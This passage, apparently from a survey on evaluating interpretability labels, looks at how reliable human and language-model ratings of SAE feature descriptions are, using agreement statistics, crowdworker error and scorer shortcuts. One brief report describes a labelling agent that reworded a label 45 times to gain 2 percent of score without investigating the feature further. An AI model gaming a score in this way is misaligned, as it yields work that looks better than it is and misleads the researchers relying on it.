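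A rater who reviews the "sta" feature alone sees "station", "static" and "Stanford", which all fit the label. Nothing in these examples shows that "state" is missing. Testing the feature on new "sta" words could reveal the gap if someone happened to try "state", but the rater would still need to see the neighbouring feature to explain it.

Such pairs seem uncommon, at least in the SAE that Kim and colleagues used, where three experts ended up with 57, 18 and 42 affected features out of 16,384. A classifier trained on each expert's verdicts classified many of these as affected, and the experts looked only at pairs above a chosen similarity, so the true number could be higher. It could also be higher in SAEs with millions of features, given what *A is for Absorption* found about size.

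### Fifty labels examined by hand

A forum post by Parkhamchuk and Payne gives some idea of how often these faults occur together. For a project in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, they examined the first 50 features of an SAE with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the labels using Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring labels.

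They set a demanding standard. A label had to account for most of the feature's activations, hold up against edge cases, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on the model's output, and do all this in one or two short sentences. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38 percent) failed:

| Main fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes inputs although the feature is better explained by its output | 7 |
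| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or far too long | 3 |

The failure rate depends on the standard, which Parkhamchuk and Payne both set and applied themselves. The three unclear labels were technically correct, but one used 89 words to list days and times when 14 words about formal event announcements would have been enough. Without these three, the failure rate is 32 percent. A reviewer who counted only factually wrong labels would have reported 4 percent for the same 50 features.

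Several of the 19 would probably have passed an ordinary spot-check. One of the two factually wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". A short token ending in "u" is a short substring, so the label fits the strongest examples, just as "drinks" fits passages about coffee.

For the seven output-side features, by contrast, an input label may fit every text the rater sees and still miss what the feature makes the model write next, which those texts do not show. One feature in the audit seems to prepare the model to write a word connected with applications. Delphi does not use the words that a feature makes more likely, so its explainer could not detect this effect. Raters can detect it if researchers show them those words, as Bricken and colleagues and Marks and colleagues did in the studies described earlier.

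### When experts write the labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent, a language model that could test hypotheses about a feature by writing its own examples and intervening on the model. They compared its labels with Delphi's and with labels by human interpretability researchers, who could run their own tests on Neuronpedia. On the 27 features that all three labelled, the average scores were:

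| Test | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

The embedding test compares numerical representations of a label and the texts to measure how similar they are in meaning, so no language model has to apply the label. The post's summary reports 58 percent for experts, 82 for the agent and 84 for Delphi, but the experts' figure is a detection score and the other two are averages. When the same measure is used for both, the experts were 27 points behind Delphi on detection and 16 points behind on average. That is still a large gap, and the experts had the best score on only one of the 27 features.

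Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better but the scorer could not use them. The experts had tried to cover weak activations, which made up more than 98 percent of all firings and were much noisier than the strong ones. Their labels therefore contained qualifications, which the scorer handled poorly.

One example strongly supports this. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection, while the expert's label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent. Any text that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, and few random texts would contain the two extra phrases. A competent reader should have done about as well with either label, so the drop of nearly 40 points looks like a scorer error.

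The other reading is that many of the experts' labels were worse for predicting where the feature fires. The claim that they were better rests on the criteria the experts were trying to meet, and the post reports no independent test of it. One expert label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored about 30 percent on detection, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne say it proved accurate in manual testing, but a label that leads a reader to the wrong answer most of the time is a poor description in at least that respect, even if the expert who wrote it understood the feature.

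Their third conclusion, which they call weak evidence, is that many SAE features may have no clean one-sentence description. This would limit every method's score and could explain why the agent did no better than Delphi. It does not explain why the experts did so much worse than both, since such a limit would hold all three down to a similar level.

Deciding between the first two readings would require people, or a much stronger scorer than Haiku 4.5, to use both sets of labels to predict activations on new texts that include weak activations and near misses. Until that is done, the table is weak evidence that experts label badly and stronger evidence that a label can score well without being written carefully. The agent drifted towards Delphi's style because that style scored well, and in one run it reworded a label 45 times trying to gain 2 percent, without investigating the feature further.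 A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

### Reading the label first

A label could also pass because the rater reads it before the examples and then interprets them to fit. Someone who has just read "cooking instructions" may take a page of oven temperatures to be cooking instructions. This seems likely, and many review screens put the label at the top, but there is very little direct evidence for it.

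The closest thing to a test comes from Kim and colleagues, whose software groups similar phrases from three explainers' labels into clusters. Two of their three experts worked out a feature's pattern from the examples before looking at the clusters, and the third read the clusters first. For one feature, the third expert read "missing", looked for the idea of something missing, found few matches and decided that the labels needed revision. After a closer look revealed phrases such as "citation omitted", the expert accepted the labels. The expert reversed two other verdicts in the same way. Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information, and recommend showing the evidence before the label.

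The recommendation is sensible, but three reversals by one person cannot establish the effect. The experts chose their own order of reading, so the third expert may have differed from the others in other ways. Reading the phrase first also made this expert too strict, because the examples expressed the idea in other words, whereas the worry about spot-checks is that raters will be too lenient.

No one seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned raters to see feature labels before or after the examples, though one would be cheap to run. Until someone runs one, the case for hiding the label at first rests on general knowledge of anchoring and on the practical advantage that a rater who has already written down a pattern can compare the label with it.

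The same question arises for language models that act as judges. In part of the filter that Meng and colleagues used to select training labels, the judge reads the label before the examples. At a later stage, they warn the judge to be conservative with vague labels such as "things" or "important words". Such a warning helps with obviously empty labels but would not help with "drinks", which sounds specific.

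### Deliberately wrong labels

When raters approve 80 percent of a sample of labels, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would approve a label that is wrong. Researchers can find out by mixing in some labels that they know to be wrong. Suppose raters approve a share A of the real labels and a share w of the planted wrong ones, and suppose they approve every correct label. The share of real labels that are correct is then

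p = (A − w) / (1 − w)

If raters approve every correct label and 20 percent of the wrong ones, an overall approval rate of 80 percent means that 75 percent of the real labels are correct. If they approve 60 percent of the wrong ones, the same overall rate means that only half are correct. If they approve 80 percent of the wrong ones, it is no evidence that any label is correct.

Automated evaluations already include controls of this kind. Huang and colleagues paired labels with randomly chosen neurons and got an F1 of zero, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs. Paulo and colleagues' randomly assigned labels scored close to chance. Tian and colleagues ran a similar control with human raters, but mismatched texts instead of labels. Sixteen of their 102 items showed a text written for a different feature, and the raters rated all 16 unrelated or only weakly related. None of the human studies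 of SAE labels described so far reports planting wrong labels among the real ones.

The formula is accurate only if real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, so the choice of planted labels matters. If researchers give the coffee feature a label about tennis, any attentive rater will reject it. This tests attention, and w would be low even for raters who always accept "drinks" and "coffee shops". For a more demanding control, researchers can make a correct label slightly too broad or too narrow, or swap the labels of two similar features.

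*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* suggests how hard such swaps could be to detect. One layer of the model had five features with labels about coffee, including one about cafés and coffee culture and another about coffee's cultural significance. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how all five features responded to every term. They found no pattern of features responding most to their own terms, as they should have if the labels had distinguished them. A rater who saw two of these labels swapped would probably approve both, and might not be wrong to do so, because the labels are so similar.

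## How far raters agree, and how often they are wrong

Researchers can measure how often raters are wrong only if they know the correct answers, which they rarely do for feature labels. They more often report how far raters agree, because they can always give two people the same items and compare their judgments.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. When most labels pass, it can be high even if the raters disagree about nearly all the bad ones. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 labels, each passes 95, and they give the same verdict on 92:

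| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 91 | 4 |
| First rater fails | 4 | 1 |

The two raters each rejected five labels, but they had only one rejection in common. A list of bad labels would therefore depend heavily on which rater made it.

Two people who passed 95 percent of labels at random, without reading any, would agree nearly as often. They would both pass a label 90.25 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both fail it 0.25 percent of the time, which makes 90.5 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance from each rater's pass rate, then

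κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the two raters above, κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

Kappa also depends on the mix of labels in the sample. Two raters who each get 10 percent of verdicts wrong, independently of each other, agree on 82 percent of labels whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the labels are good, but only 0.25 if 95 percent are good. A low kappa on a sample of mostly good labels is therefore weak evidence of bad rating, and kappas from different samples are hard to compare.

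When raters give scores instead of a pass or fail, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether the items that one rater scores highly also get high scores from the other. Correlation ignores consistent differences in strictness. If one rater always gives a point less than the other, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though they never give the same score. With a pass mark of 4 out of 5, the stricter rater would fail everything that the other gave a 4. Weighted kappa is lower when raters differ in this way. In its quadratic form, each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

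### Two researchers and 40 features

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these measures for the same two raters. Its system describes what activates an SAE feature, what the feature makes the model write, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature activates on tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The third description, which the paper calls the functional interpretation, is that the feature leads from tourism to specific places.

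Two researchers with experience in SAE interpretability rated from 1 to 5 how plausible this third description was for each of 40 features. They worked independently and did not know the system's own scores. They also sorted each feature by whether its input and output expressed the same concept, different concepts with a supported link, or had no supported link.

| What the two researchers judged | Agreement | Kappa |
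|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, pass (4 or 5) or fail | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Plausibility, full scale | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (weighted) |
| Relation between input and output | 70.0% | 0.576 |

Raw agreement on passing is 92.5 percent, almost the same as the invented raters' 92 percent, but the kappa is 0.83 instead of 0.16. The kappas differ because Liu and colleagues chose features with low, middle and high scores, which gave the researchers plenty of chances to agree on a failure. The published figures imply about 57 percent agreement by chance, which fits a sample where the more common verdict made up roughly 70 percent of the total.

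Forty features is a small sample. The researchers disagreed on three of them, and three more disagreements would have lowered the kappa to about 0.65.

The two researchers found it harder to agree on how input and output were related. The figures imply a chance agreement of about 29 percent. If both researchers had used the three categories at the same rates, chance agreement could not have been below a third, so they must have favoured different categories. One of the paper's main findings, that 70.7 percent of 215 features have inputs and outputs that differ in meaning, depends on the same sorting. The team did that sorting with a language model's help and their own review. If two specialists differ on 12 of 40 features, another team could arrive at a noticeably different percentage.

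The high kappas measure agreement only on whether a connection between two descriptions is plausible. The researchers also rated whether labels fit the texts on which their features fire, but Liu and colleagues report no agreement figures for those ratings.

### Finding the intruder

The intruder test has an answer key, so it can measure raters' accuracy as well as their agreement. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used it on SAEs they had trained for SmolLM2 135M, a very small open language model.

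In each round, the rater sees five snippets of 32 tokens each and has to pick the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it at similar strengths, while the intruder activates other features. The researchers highlight the tokens that activate the feature in the four snippets, and about as many random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

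Human raters averaged 65 percent accuracy across 56 features, and 78 percent when the snippets came from the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent, close to guessing, on one in seven. If raters guess whenever they don't recognise the pattern, 65 percent accuracy means they recognise it in only about 56 percent of rounds, because some guesses are right. Accuracy of 78 percent means they recognise it in about 73 percent of rounds.

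A wrong answer can mean that the feature has no clear pattern or that the rater missed it. The test cannot distinguish these cases, so the 65 percent score reflects both these features and these raters. Paulo and Belrose did the human rating themselves. They mixed the features so that the same one rarely came up several times in a row, and they hid the activation strength. Wanting the features to do well could not have raised the score much, because recorded activations determine the right answer. Their experience could have raised it, because people who study features for a living may recognise patterns that other raters would miss.

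The test may also be easier than it looks. The highlighting in the intruder falls on arbitrary words, which could help raters spot it. The intruder also comes from the examples of other features, so it will rarely look much like the examples of the feature being tested.

Paulo and Belrose compared two people's accuracy on 40 features and found a correlation of 0.87. This is high, but each feature's score came from only three to five rounds, so luck plays a large part. With four rounds, a score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. A person whose true accuracy on a feature is 65 percent would get all four right 18 percent of the time and one or none right 13 percent of the time.

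If the two people had seen different snippets, this luck should have pulled the correlation well below 0.87, even if they understood the features equally well. They may have seen the same snippets, so an unusually easy or hard set would have raised or lowered both scores together. Either way, the correlation is encouraging evidence about which features people find easy, but it doesn't make the score for any single feature reliable.

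### Crowdworkers and clear pictures

The best measurement of human error comes from image recognition, where a dataset's existing labels can serve as an answer key. In their 2025 study of crowdsourced checks, Oikarinen and colleagues picked five neurons from ResNet-50, an image classifier, that responded to clear concepts such as "lizard". Nine raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each of 300 images.

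The raters saw a concept and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. They did not judge whether the label suited the neuron. The researchers compared the selections with the class labels in ImageNet, the images' source, and found that the raters were wrong 13 percent of the time.

The raters were experienced, each with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 percent. But they earned five cents for each set of 15 images and spent about 15 seconds on it, or roughly a second per image.

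The revised version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), reports an error rate of about 23 percent. Its test was larger, with ten neurons, 600 images per neuron and again nine raters per image. The two figures come from different neurons and images, so the higher one doesn't necessarily mean that the raters got worse, and neither figure can be applied to another task. ImageNet's reference labels also contain mistakes, so the rater may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors.

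Thirteen percent may sound tolerable, but it is far too high for a rare concept. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 images contain lizards and one rater judges them all. The rater correctly marks about 44 of the 50. Among the other 49,950 images, an error rate of 13 percent produces about 6,500 false positives, so fewer than one in a hundred marked images contains a lizard. A majority vote helps, but less than one might hope:

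| Raters per image | False positives at 13% error | False positives at 23% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,500 | 11,500 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 6,700 |
| 9 | 150 | 1,700 |

At an error rate of 23 percent, three raters do about as badly as a single rater at 13 percent.

The table assumes that raters err independently and equally often on every image. People probably mistake a truck for a lizard less often than they mistake a newt for one, so the real numbers could be lower. But even a 1 percent error rate would produce about 500 false positives, ten for each real lizard.

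These errors can make a perfect label look useless. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on all 50 lizard images and on nothing else. The correlation between its activations and the true presence of lizards is 1. If one rater with a 13 percent error rate judges which images contain lizards, the measured correlation drops to about 0.07, and taking the majority vote of three such raters raises it only to 0.14.

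### Choosing which images people rate

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to measure that correlation anyway, because it takes all images into account and avoids the recall-only flaw of rating the strongest examples. For N images, let a_i be the neuron's activation on image i, and let c_i be 1 if the image contains the labelled concept and 0 if not. With μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, the correlation is

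ρ = (1/N) Σ [(a_i − μ_a) / σ_a] × [(c_i − μ_c) / σ_c]

A computer can easily record every a_i, but people have to supply the c_i, and a small random sample of images isn't enough. If 50 of 50,000 images contain lizards, a random sample of 90 has a 91 percent chance of including none, which would make the correlation impossible to estimate.

The researchers therefore use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for the uneven selection. The best images to pick are those that contribute most to the sum, whether positively or negatively. Finding them requires the c_i, which are still unknown, so they use estimates from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The probability of picking image i is roughly proportional to |ā_i × ĉ_i|, where ā_i is the first bracket in the formula and ĉ_i is SigLIP's estimate of the second.

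The correction gives each picked image a weight of p_i / q_i, where p_i is its probability under uniform sampling and q_i is the probability that the method used. An image that was 20 times as likely to come up counts for a twentieth as much. For a sample of n images, with c̄_i for the standardised human verdict, the estimate is

ρ̂ = (1/n) Σ (p_i / q_i) × ā_i × c̄_i

SigLIP could wrongly give a relevant image almost no chance of selection. If that image were sampled anyway, its very large weight would distort the result. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses uniform sampling a fifth of the time. Every image keeps at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling alone, so no weight can exceed 5.

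The benefit of guided sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* tested this in a simulation with 180 images per neuron and no rating errors. For concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, guided sampling cut the average error in the estimated correlation from 68 percent to 9 percent. For concepts it recognised little better than chance, the error was 27 percent with or without guidance. Choosing images by activation alone, which needs no second model, also improves considerably on uniform sampling.

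### Pooling the ratings

The second part of the method deals with rating errors. Majority voting ignores how rare the concept is, so Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept is present. If y of m raters say yes, η is their error rate and π is the probability before anyone has looked, then

P(present) = π(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) / [π(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) + (1 − π) η^y (1 − η)^(m−y)]

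The 2026 settings are an error rate of 23 percent and a starting probability of 5 percent. If two of three raters say that an image contains a lizard, a majority vote counts it as a lizard. The formula gives only a 15 percent probability that the image contains one, because lizards are so rare that the two raters are more likely to be mistaken. If all three raters say yes, the probability rises to 66 percent.

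The starting probability can be the same for every image, or it can come from SigLIP. Using SigLIP gives more accurate results for the same money, but it also makes them depend heavily on SigLIP's estimate. In the 2025 version, that estimate can go as low as 0.1 percent, and each image has two raters with an assumed error rate of 13 percent. If SigLIP's estimate is 0.1 percent and both raters say that the lizard is there, the final probability is still only about 4 percent.

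This affects the results of the main study, which compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, a method by two of the same researchers that uses SigLIP to help write its labels, came first. On the second classifier, its labels had an average correlation of 0.10 when every image had the same starting probability, against 0.09 for the older CLIP-Dissect. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, that difference was well within chance (p = 0.43). With SigLIP's estimates as starting probabilities, the averages rose to 0.25 and 0.16, and the difference was highly significant (p = 0.004).

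SigLIP may have removed noise that was hiding a real difference. Replacing it with its successor, SigLIP 2, gave much the same ranking. But the two models probably fail in some of the same ways, and a label that SigLIP helped to write has an advantage when SigLIP is also used to evaluate it. The ranking on the second classifier therefore depends partly on a model's output, even though the study was crowdsourced.

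### Three different costs

At 0.4 cents per rating, having three people rate all 50,000 images costs about $600 for a single label, or $600,000 for the 1,000 labels in the main study. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that rating only a uniform sample of the images would have cost $108,000 for the whole study, at the same accuracy as their method, which cost $720.

The revised version is more cautious in almost every respect:

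| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rater error | 13% | 23% |
| Images rated per label | 90 | 180 |
| Raters per image | 2 | 3 |
| Saving from choosing images | about 30-fold | about 13-fold |
| Saving from pooling ratings | about 5-fold | about 3-fold |
| Whole study, uniform sampling | $108,000 | about $90,000 |
| Whole study, their method | $720 | $2,160 |
| Expected error in the correlation | 12–16% | 20–25% |

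The 2026 figures are the ones to use. The expected error is proportional to the measured correlation, so a correlation of 0.20 would typically be off by 0.04 or 0.05. These measurements are accurate enough to compare averages over 100 neurons, but small differences between individual labels are unreliable.

The method would need some changes for SAE features. SigLIP works on images, so a language model would have to estimate which texts fit a label, and texts take longer to judge than photographs. With 180 texts, three raters per text and one minute per rating, checking one label would take nine hours of human time.

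### When raters share a mistake

If two raters disagree about whether a label passes, one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 8 percent of labels means their error rates average at least 4 percent. Agreement doesn't limit how high the error rates can be, because both raters can be wrong about the same label. Suppose 20 of the 91 labels that both raters passed in the invented example are too broad, like "drinks" for a feature that fires only on coffee. Both raters are wrong about all 20, but their agreement is still 92 percent and their kappa is still 0.16.

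There is some evidence that the crowdworkers shared mistakes. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure of agreement for groups of more than two raters. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a kappa of 0.395 for the test in which raters were wrong 23 percent of the time. If each rater had erred independently and at that rate on every image, kappa could not have exceeded 0.29, whatever share of the images contained the concept. Part of the difference could come from errors that went mostly in one direction, for instance if raters missed concepts more often than they saw ones that weren't there. The more natural explanation is that some images misled many raters.

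The researchers also fitted the ratings with a model in which the error rate varies between images and concepts. The fit implies that, for about 12 percent of image–concept pairs, a rater is more likely to be wrong than right. When used to pool ratings, this model did slightly worse than the simple one, perhaps because nine ratings are too few to estimate an error rate for each image. It still seems to describe the mistakes more realistically.

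When most people mislabel an image, adding raters makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. If 60 percent of people take a newt for a lizard, the majority vote will be wrong 65 percent of the time with three raters, 73 percent with nine, and about 98 percent with 101.

More careful raters agree more. When three of the researchers rated 150 images for each of the ten neurons, their kappa was 0.774, about twice that of the crowdworkers. In the main study, which used randomly chosen neurons and real machine-written labels, the crowdworkers' kappa was only 0.274 for one classifier and 0.191 for the other. Bad labels explain some of this low agreement. For example, one labelling method sometimes produced the label "Undetermined Selectivity", and nobody can judge whether a photograph matches it.

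Expert raters are less likely to be careless, but they can still be misled by gaps in the examples they see. If the two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues had relied on the same incomplete examples, their kappa would have been just as high.

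## Using a small human sample to vouch for an automated scorer

People can carefully grade a few hundred labels, but not a million. Many researchers therefore have people grade a small sample, show that a language model's grades agree with the human grades, and then use the model alone to grade the rest.

This procedure assumes that the sample resembles the labels people didn't grade, that they graded the sample correctly, and that the scorer agreed with them because it compared each label with what the feature does, not because of some accident of the test.

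High agreement can hide any of these failures. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are too broad, like "drinks" for a feature that fires on coffee, and raters who see only texts where the feature fires pass all 100. A scorer that also passes everything agrees with them perfectly, while a better scorer that rejects the 20 broad labels agrees on only 80. Researchers who picked the scorer that agreed more with people would pick the worse one.

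### The 81-label study

Paulo and colleagues compared five automated scores with human grades. Raters saw a label with a text and gave the label one of four grades, ranging from "not related to the text" to describing the activation of the tokens. Each label's human score was its average grade over at least five texts. The raters graded 81 labels in 700 texts.

The team then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the labels in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The last column below converts this correlation into the chance that the automated score and the people put two randomly chosen labels in the same order, where guessing would give 50 percent. The conversion assumes that both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped.

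| Automated score | Rank correlation with people | Same order for two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | about 75% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | about 71% |
| Detection | 0.59 | about 71% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | about 62% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | about 61% |

Surprisal measures whether a language model better predicts the texts that activate a feature when given the feature's label. Embedding compares the label and the text by similarity of meaning. It costs only about $50 per 100,000 features, and Paulo and colleagues recommend it for quick comparisons and for separating clearly bad labels from good ones.

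Even fuzzing ranks one in four pairs of labels differently than people do. Its scores are accurate enough to compare two large groups of labels, but not to accept or reject a single label. Some of the mismatch must come from the human grades, which are noisy too.

With 81 labels, the true correlation with human grades could plausibly be between 0.55 and 0.79 for fuzzing and between 0.42 and 0.72 for detection, so it is uncertain whether fuzzing really agrees better with people. Its higher correlation may also come from the question the raters answered. They judged whether a label described the active tokens in a text, which is close to what a fuzzing scorer does. Detection also tests whether a label wrongly covers texts where the feature is inactive, and the human grades seem to contain little or no information about that. Detection's lower correlation therefore doesn't show that it is the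 worse test.

The result also applies only to the scoring model that was tested. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower fuzzing and detection scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70b. A team that changes the model can't assume that the old human sample validates the new scores.

### A 97 percent match and a correlation of 0.74

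Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *C2R*. They developed a way of training SAEs that reduces feature absorption, and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check that the features stayed interpretable. In their user study, GPT-5-mini matched people on 97.3 percent of predictions, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the human scores.

Three annotators labeled 30 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, the annotator read texts on which it fires, wrote a one-sentence label, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would make it fire, for a total of 450 predictions per annotator. GPT-5-mini did the same prediction task using a machine-written label for each feature.

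| | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that differed from GPT-5-mini's, out of 450 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Correlation of scores with GPT-5-mini's | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The two rows measure different things. The match counts single predictions, and many of these are easy. In the example Jin and colleagues print, the label is about round shapes, and five of the 15 passages mention something round or circular. Most of the others are about unrelated matters, such as Facebook or a Syrian widow. Only the passage about the "eleventh round" of a racing series takes any thought.

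An annotator and GPT-5-mini can match on 97 percent of predictions and have a correlation of only 0.74 if scores vary little between features. The correlation compares scores, presumably one per feature, where the score is the share of the 15 passages that the annotator or model got right. On average, an annotator and GPT-5-mini differed on 12 of the 450 predictions, and each difference moves a feature's two scores apart by one passage in 15. Suppose the 12 differences fall on 12 different features and the annotator scores higher in half of them. The correlation is then about 0.98 if the features' scores typically vary by three passages, but about 0.75 if they vary by only 0.9 of a passage. GPT-5-mini's average score in the main evaluation was about 0.92 for these kinds of SAE, or roughly 14 passages out of 15, which leaves little room for variation.

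Both numbers are correct, but they have different uses. Judging which features have the better labels requires the correlation, which with 30 features could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87.

The high match also includes shared mistakes. If the 30 features were typical, GPT-5-mini got about 35 of its 450 predictions wrong. The model and the human annotator differed on only 12 passages, so they made the same mistake on at least 23. Some features probably fire, or fail to fire, in places that no reader of their examples would expect.

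Because the annotators wrote their own labels, they never judged the machine-written ones. The study shows that a person who does the whole task, from reading examples to predicting, makes nearly the same predictions as the models. The study is weaker evidence that GPT-5-mini can distinguish a good machine-written label from a poor one.

GPT-5-mini graded all five kinds of SAE in the paper's comparison, but the human sample covered only two. Four of the five had average scores between 0.912 and 0.924. Jin and colleagues conclude only that their method does not significantly affect interpretability, but a study of 30 features can't show that the scorer would have detected a small decline. They also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, whose scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, but two models from the same family may share mistakes as easily as a person and a model do.

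### Asking people which label is better

OpenAI used people to check its scores from the start. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the GPT-2 labels, acknowledges contractors who wrote and evaluated explanations. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, people preferred the explanations that scored well, but the simulator had not reached human performance.

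The preference test addressed the worry that an explanation could help a model predict activations while meaning little to a human reader. If people prefer high-scoring explanations, this is unlikely to be the usual case.

A general preference for high-scoring labels doesn't show that the score can rank the best ones, though. Among labels in the same collection that scored at least 0.8, Huang and colleagues found almost no relation between score and accuracy. Both findings can be true because telling a good label from a hopeless one is much easier than ranking two good ones.

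Researchers can also count agreement in preference studies in very different ways. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compared a language-model judge with one human annotator on 100 items. For each item, both assessed which of two predicted labels was better, with each prediction shown beside the label it was supposed to match. They gave the same answer on 64 items and opposite answers on three. On most of the rest, it seems, one saw a tie and the other a small difference. Agreement is therefore 64 percent if only identical answers count, 81.25 percent with partial credit for near-agreement, and 97 percent if everything except opposite answers counts, so a reader needs to know which method produced the reported figure.

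### Agreement for the wrong reason

People and a scorer can agree because both reward the same flaw. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) found an early case of this with models that explain their answers in words. A second model, the simulator, used the explanation to predict the first model's answer. Because an explanation can simply give the answer away, the paper also reports a score that corrects for such leaks. Human quality ratings followed the simulator's raw accuracy but not the corrected score. Anyone choosing between the two measures by their agreement with those ratings would have chosen raw accuracy, which rewards leaks.

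When experts did the prediction task themselves instead of rating quality, their results did correlate with the simulator's corrected scores, though only at 0.29. To validate a scorer, it seems more informative to have people do its task than to ask them how good an explanation looks.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows that simple rules can pass the standard tests for feature labels without using the label at all. Its main evidence comes from Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for an SAE on GPT-2 small, covering 1,001 scoring runs on 500 random features. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70b did the scoring in nearly all of these runs.

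In these runs, each feature has 20 snippets on which it fires and five on which it doesn't. The software cuts each firing snippet to center the strongest activation, on the ninth of 17 tokens, and the peak is there in 91.3 percent of them. It marks strongly active tokens in the firing snippets, so the marks nearly always include the middle one. In the other five snippets, it chooses the marks at random but restarts its random-number generator from the same point each time, so the marks land in the same places in every snippet, almost never in the middle. These snippets also have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9 in the firing snippets.

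A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked can exploit this. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of firing snippets accepted and the share of silent ones rejected, so guessing gets 0.5.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rule: is the middle token marked? | 0.979 |
| The same rule, if the silent snippets' marks fell at random | 0.880 |
| Rule: how many marks are there? | 0.969 |
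| Language-model scorers, using the label | 0.838 |

The second row is there because the stored runs don't record which tokens had marks. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If that guess is wrong, the positions in the silent snippets are wrong too. With random positions, the middle-token rule still has a higher average score than the scorers, but it beats them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions, so its result is more reliable.

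Other test sets have similar faults. On 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, the snippets are longer and the peak can be anywhere. The middle-token rule is nearly useless there, scoring 0.552, but the counting rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the scorers. The current version of Delphi puts a mark at the same position in every silent snippet, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. When Chen built test items with Delphi, ten of the 50 test examples for each feature had also been given to the explainer. If the same overlap occurred in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, Delphi's labels had a small advantage over the expert labels that scored poorly there.

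### Whether the scorers used the shortcut

A shortcut in the data doesn't prove that the scorers used it. The best evidence comes from snippets where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. There were 16 of these for each of three scorers: 11 firing snippets without a mark in the middle and five silent ones with a mark there. The scorers accepted nine, nine and ten of the 11 firing snippets and rejected all five silent ones, so each was right on 14 or 15 of the 16. Their average of 0.838 also suggests that they weren't relying on the rule, since following it consistently would have produced a higher score.

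Sixteen snippets are very few, and they give no information about the counting rule. The scorers tended to do better on features where that rule did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Chen leaves open whether the scorers used the number of marks or whether some features fire in a sharper pattern that makes both methods more accurate.

The shortcut still weakens a high score as evidence that the scorer used the labels. On these snippets, a method with no access to the labels can do better than a scorer with 84 percent accuracy. Agreement with people would not show that the scorer used the labels if the people worked from the same marked snippets, because they could notice the pattern too.

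The danger is more serious for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored snippets to predict which tokens fire, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. A copy trained without labels reached 0.438, 83 percent as high. On ordinary text without the centred peaks, the model trained with labels fell to 0.193.

### The same feature under different settings

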